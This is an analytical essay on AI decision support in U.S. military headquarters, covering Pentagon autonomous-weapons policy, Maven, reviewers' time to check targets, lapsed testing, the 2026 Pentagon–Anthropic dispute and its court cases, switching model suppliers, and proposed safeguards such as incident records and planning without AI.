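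The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must test weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts, make the controls understandable to trained operators, and use data sources that staff can audit. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Lawfare points out that the directive does not ban any type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon think it does.

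The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". Decision support like Maven largely falls outside the directive, because Maven finds and ranks targets but an officer selects one and a separate unit fires. The line is not perfectly clear, because a weapon's own software may also find and rank targets for an operator. Even if officials treated Maven and the guns it supports as one semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply but the senior review would not, since semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. The AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover all its AI, but they only require staff to have "an appropriate understanding" of it and set no minimum review time or maximum error rate.

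*Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and commands weapons, so that a system would not be exempt from review just because its decisions are made on a server instead of inside a drone. But the definition would still apply only when no human operator intervenes. It would not cover a headquarters where an officer approves each target after ten seconds, even if the officer almost never catches an error.

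NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and to review it every year. In a letter on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes Gallego's warning that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm. He also told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

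In July a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but that approval does not make them law. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called that month for clearer definitions, because people routinely confuse the terms in the Pentagon's directive. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive.

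Other parts of NSPM-11 may matter more to staff officers. The White House also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, a curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, and standard methods for testing it. These could apply to decision support whether or not it counts as a weapon. How much they improve review will depend on whether officers must show that they catch errors or only attend a course.

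### Does AI give officers more time to check?

Supporters of these systems can reply that AI takes over clerical work and gives officers more time to think. The brigade at Fort Polk did spend some of the time it saved on war-gaming. But Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems which reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over judgement they should keep.

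Whether officers gain time for checking also depends on how much more work the headquarters takes on. Suppose the twenty reviewers have 28.8 minutes per case and spend 20 of them collecting documents and images, leaving 8.8 for checking. Software then cuts the collecting to four minutes.

| Cases a day | Collecting, per case | Checking, per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, without the software | 20 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
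| 1,000, with the software | 4 minutes | 24.8 minutes |
| 2,250, with the software | 4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| 5,000, with the software | 4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

With these assumed numbers, the headquarters could more than double its output without reducing the time for checking. At 5,000 cases a day, the same software would leave reviewers about a fifth of the time they had before. The reply is therefore right about what AI makes possible, but commanders decide how to use the time saved, and one who wants more targets may use all of it to produce them.

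A hasty review may then result from policy rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that standard procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They doubt the reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions, and think the system's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. Training individual officers to be sceptical would do little to change such a choice.

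CSET recommends examinations for people who use decision support in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and a record of both software flaws and user mistakes. A headquarters could also measure c directly by planting known errors among the recommendations, with a safeguard to stop any from leading to a strike. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. Staff would need to plant several hundred errors, on night shifts as well as day shifts, to tell whether reviewers catch closer to half of them or closer to 60%. If they planted only twenty and reviewers caught ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

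## What can go wrong in a headquarters that depends on AI?

Even officers who check every recommendation depend on others to test the model, keep the network working and continue supplying the software. The officers also need enough experience to recognise a bad plan. The evidence on these risks is uneven. In 2026 the Pentagon gave up its main supplier of language models for secret work, and two courts examined how that happened, but nobody appears to have measured whether staff officers are losing skill.

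### Old checks went before new ones were ready

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the department's own rules on testing, contracting and hiring, but not rules that Congress has written into law. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old rules were worth removing, but they object that the Pentagon removed them before it had another way to evaluate the new software.

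In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began to write clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to in-person work. Congress authorised a protected setting for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to decide who is accountable for it. By August the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

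If nobody measures how often the software is wrong, a commander can't tell when to go back to the old method, and may let that method lapse because it is slower. In the latest public comparison, from the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. The models have probably improved since then, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed. The software can still be useful when it is less accurate, because it also searches pictures that no analyst would have time to open.

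Kane and Chaudhry would let new models provisionally pass the security review, which checks whether a program would endanger the network, and then monitor them. They would not relax the capability test, which checks whether a model does what its maker says. They want Congress to pay independent laboratories to compare each new version with human analysts on secret data. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he could be expected to favour more testing, but the missed deadlines do not depend on his opinion. Until such comparisons exist, a headquarters could keep some analysts searching images by hand.

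### When the connection fails

A headquarters also loses its planning tools if it can't reach the computers they run on. The brigade at Fort Polk had a good connection, so its exercise showed little about planning under the cyberattacks and jamming that Jensen and Strohmeyer expect from China.

Suppose the staff in the bridge example needs 16 hours to plan with its software and 32 hours by hand, and the connection fails after eight hours, when half the plan is finished. If the staff has kept copies, it can do the other half by hand in 16 hours and issue the order at hour 24. The battalions then have 24 of the original 48 hours to prepare, instead of 32. If the drafts were only on the server, the staff has to start again by hand and finishes at hour 40, which leaves the battalions eight hours.

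These times are invented, but if they are roughly right, saving copies locally would remove a good part of the risk with almost no effort. An offline model like the one tested with Brazilian image analysts would be another fallback. The calculation also assumes that the staff still knows how to plan by hand.

### Do junior officers still learn to plan?

A lieutenant who adds up fuel reports every night learns which units exaggerate and how much fuel a long road march uses. Ten years later, as an operations officer, that lieutenant may see at once that a plan will run out of fuel on the second day. If software adds up the reports, the lieutenant gets more sleep but may never learn these things.

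The section chiefs who caught the AI tools' errors at Fort Polk had presumably learned to do so on staffs that wrote orders without AI. Their successors may lack that experience, because some managers already require AI for everything. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that people who had not run a product through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". The official wanted to force staff to learn to use AI, which is also a skill.

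The claim that AI erodes planning skill is so far only an argument. Kuczynski observed that staffs do better at the Army's training centres after practising the planning method, which supports the value of practice but does not involve AI. The West Point experiment measured how cadets responded to advice on one occasion, so it cannot show a decline over time. AI might even improve training, because officers learn very little from copying figures between spreadsheets and would probably learn much more by spending the time saved on war-gaming.

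A staff college could test whether planning with AI weakens officers' ability to plan without it. It could choose half its seminar groups at random to plan with AI for a term, have the others plan without it, and then give everyone the same problem on paper. If the groups that had used AI wrote worse plans or missed more planted errors, that would be some evidence of a loss of skill. The remedy would then be to have officers do some exercises by hand, especially early in their careers.

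### The contract terms that Anthropic would not drop

The best evidence about dependence on a supplier comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude provided Maven's language functions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what officers asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping them. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

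That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over the military. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

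Kane and Chaudhry consider it a problem to leave such policy to private companies, but they also think the Pentagon's poor testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of how to use the technology.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

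Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies that already relied on them, like the Pentagon, up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following morning, and American forces were still using Claude in the war in March.

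Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The worst form of dependence for a headquarters would be on a model whose supplier might disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Michael warned in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic might do this to Claude.

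The evidence before the California court showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on a military network. A newer version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. The government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and relied mainly on its lack of trust in the company. A supplier's real power over a headquarters seems to be that it can refuse to provide the next model, or provide one that behaves differently.

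Another of Michael's complaints is closer to a commander's concerns. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A staff can plan around a clear ban more easily than around a permission it may not get during a battle. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

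### Two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law allows a designation only if milder measures are not reasonably available, and she found no record of which ones the Pentagon had considered.

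The other case, under a 2018 law, went to a federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from a company it did not trust.

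On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The ruling partly conflicts with Judge Lin's, because the appeals court found none of the constitutional breaches that she did.

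On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation under the 2018 law appears to remain in force as of early December. A victory would not put Claude back into Maven, because Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier.

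### Replacing Claude took about seven months

To replace Claude, the Pentagon needed security approval for a new model on classified networks, where Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to operate. Users had also built their own routines around Claude, though a source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was simple. In mid-March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model. The Marine Corps, by contrast, had already decided not to use Claude in Maven, one of its colonels told Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* on 20 March.

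Michael told reporters in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It had planned to stop by the end of August. A South Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

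Nothing public suggests that Maven stopped working during the change. Claude was an add-on, so the map, the target lists and the links to the guns did not depend on it. The Pentagon would probably find it much harder to replace Palantir, whose software connects all of these.

It is unclear whether the new models are better. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no measurements. Another official said that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, such as the lack of access to email, so this comparison is weak evidence about the models.

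Switching models may also have made errors harder to notice. An officer who has learned that one model invents phase lines will look for those, but may not notice if its replacement gets distances wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias" early in the transition. The officers who knew Claude best would have the most to relearn. Kahn's concern is a prediction, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published error rates from before and after the change.

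### Eight suppliers instead of one

Michael has said that relying on a single model is a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies that may supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. A headquarters can now switch if one supplier refuses its terms or falls behind.

More suppliers also mean more models to test. If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 a year to evaluate. If each evaluation took 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time, and each would have to cover tasks as different as summarising orders and ranking targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not added the evaluators, computers or lawyers to match.

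The other suppliers might also object to some uses. OpenAI signed an agreement for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict what it can do with their technology. The rule makes a sudden refusal less likely, but it could exclude the most accurate model if that model's maker insists on conditions.

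A headquarters can do little about national contracts, but it can make a change of model less disruptive. It could keep its instructions and document formats in ordinary files that work with any model. It could also keep a set of past orders for which officers already know the right answers. When a new model arrived, the staff could test it on those orders to find its typical mistakes before using it on a real mission.

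### Who decides when everyone sees the same map?

Under the doctrine of mission command, commanders state their intent and let subordinates choose how to fulfil it. In the bridge example, the division tells the brigade to take the bridge so that other units can cross, and the brigade decides how. This worked partly because the general could not see much of what the companies were doing. Palantir, in documents quoted by CSIS, describes Maven as giving users "a live, synchronized view" of the battle.

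A general who sees a company standing still near a river may be tempted to call its captain and order an advance. The general may not know that the captain is waiting for engineers to clear mines, and the brigade commander may not know about the call. If this happens often, captains will learn to wait for instructions and will be badly prepared to decide alone when the enemy jams the network.

However, the same map can help subordinates act on their own. A captain at the upstream crossing who sees that the defenders have blown up the bridge and knows why the division wants to cross can start the alternative plan without asking anyone. The Marine Corps now has to offer Maven accounts at every level, and soldiers in Ukraine already use Delta to act on what other units have seen. Either outcome would fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI can move power up or down.

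Neither side has published measurements. Exercise organisers could count how often a senior commander gives an order directly to a unit two or more levels down, with and without the shared map. If the count were higher with the map, the division could let its general watch the companies but require all orders to go through the brigade, except in an emergency.

A shared system can also make it unclear who is responsible for an error. Army doctrine holds commanders responsible for whatever their staff does, but it does not settle who should have checked a particular entry, such as the outdated one for the school in Minab. When software drafts a campaign plan that gives every goal equal importance, it may also be unclear whether anyone chose the priorities. At the top of the government, NSPM-11 makes the reliability and control of AI one of its four main aims, but Kane and Chaudhry note that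 it does not say which office is responsible for that aim.

### Which safeguards are in use?

CSET has proposed several safeguards for units that use AI decision support, and the captains at Fort Polk recommended two more after their exercise.

| Safeguard | Who proposed it | Adoption | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations for operators involved in lethal operations | CSET | The Army was developing an eight-hour course in early 2026, apparently without such an examination | None apparent |
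| Regular certification of units | CSET | Apparently none; the XVIII Airborne Corps regularly retested its algorithms | None apparent |
| A responsible AI officer in each unit | CSET | Apparently none; Marine commands must name someone to lead the work on Maven access | None apparent |
| Records of software flaws and user mistakes | CSET | Incomplete at best; a spokesperson could not say whether a particular strike had used AI | None apparent |
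| A named person to check each type of document | Fort Polk captains | Section chiefs checked output in the exercise | No count of missed errors |
| Planning practice without AI | Fort Polk captains | Recommended after the exercise | None apparent |

Training has clearly started, but while eight hours is enough to learn how to operate the software, it is probably not enough to learn how a model fails. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon still lacked, among other things, operators who can tell when a fluent model makes things up.

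Certification has to keep up with the software. A staff that had passed an annual test with Claude in January 2026 might have been using another company's model by summer, and its certificate would have been little evidence of how well it could spot the new model's errors. Units should therefore repeat at least part of the test whenever the model changes. But if the Pentagon adopts new models within a month of their release, staffs could be taking tests constantly, so it may have to change models less often in the headquarters that approve strikes.

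The responsible AI officer would resemble the safety officers that military units already have. This person would teach colleagues about the software, report accidents to a higher headquarters and keep records. The officer who leads a unit's adoption of AI is a poor choice for this job, because each report of a failure would reflect badly on their work. Someone also has to read the reports, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has been losing staff.

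Records of incidents would probably help most, because without them nobody can tell whether the other measures reduce errors. A minimal record would list the model and version, the recommendation, who checked it and what the commander decided. Officers may hide mistakes if they expect punishment, and busy staffs will resent another form. But the armed forces already have procedures for reporting accidents, and software could fill in most of the entries.

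Practice without AI addresses more of these risks than any other measure on the list. It prepares a staff for a broken connection or a withdrawn model, and it gives junior officers a chance to do the work themselves. It takes up training time, but a brigade could begin with one such planning exercise a year. The brigade could record how long the staff took and which errors they made, then compare the results with those from exercises that used AI. The commander would then know how much extra planning time to allow if the tools stopped working.
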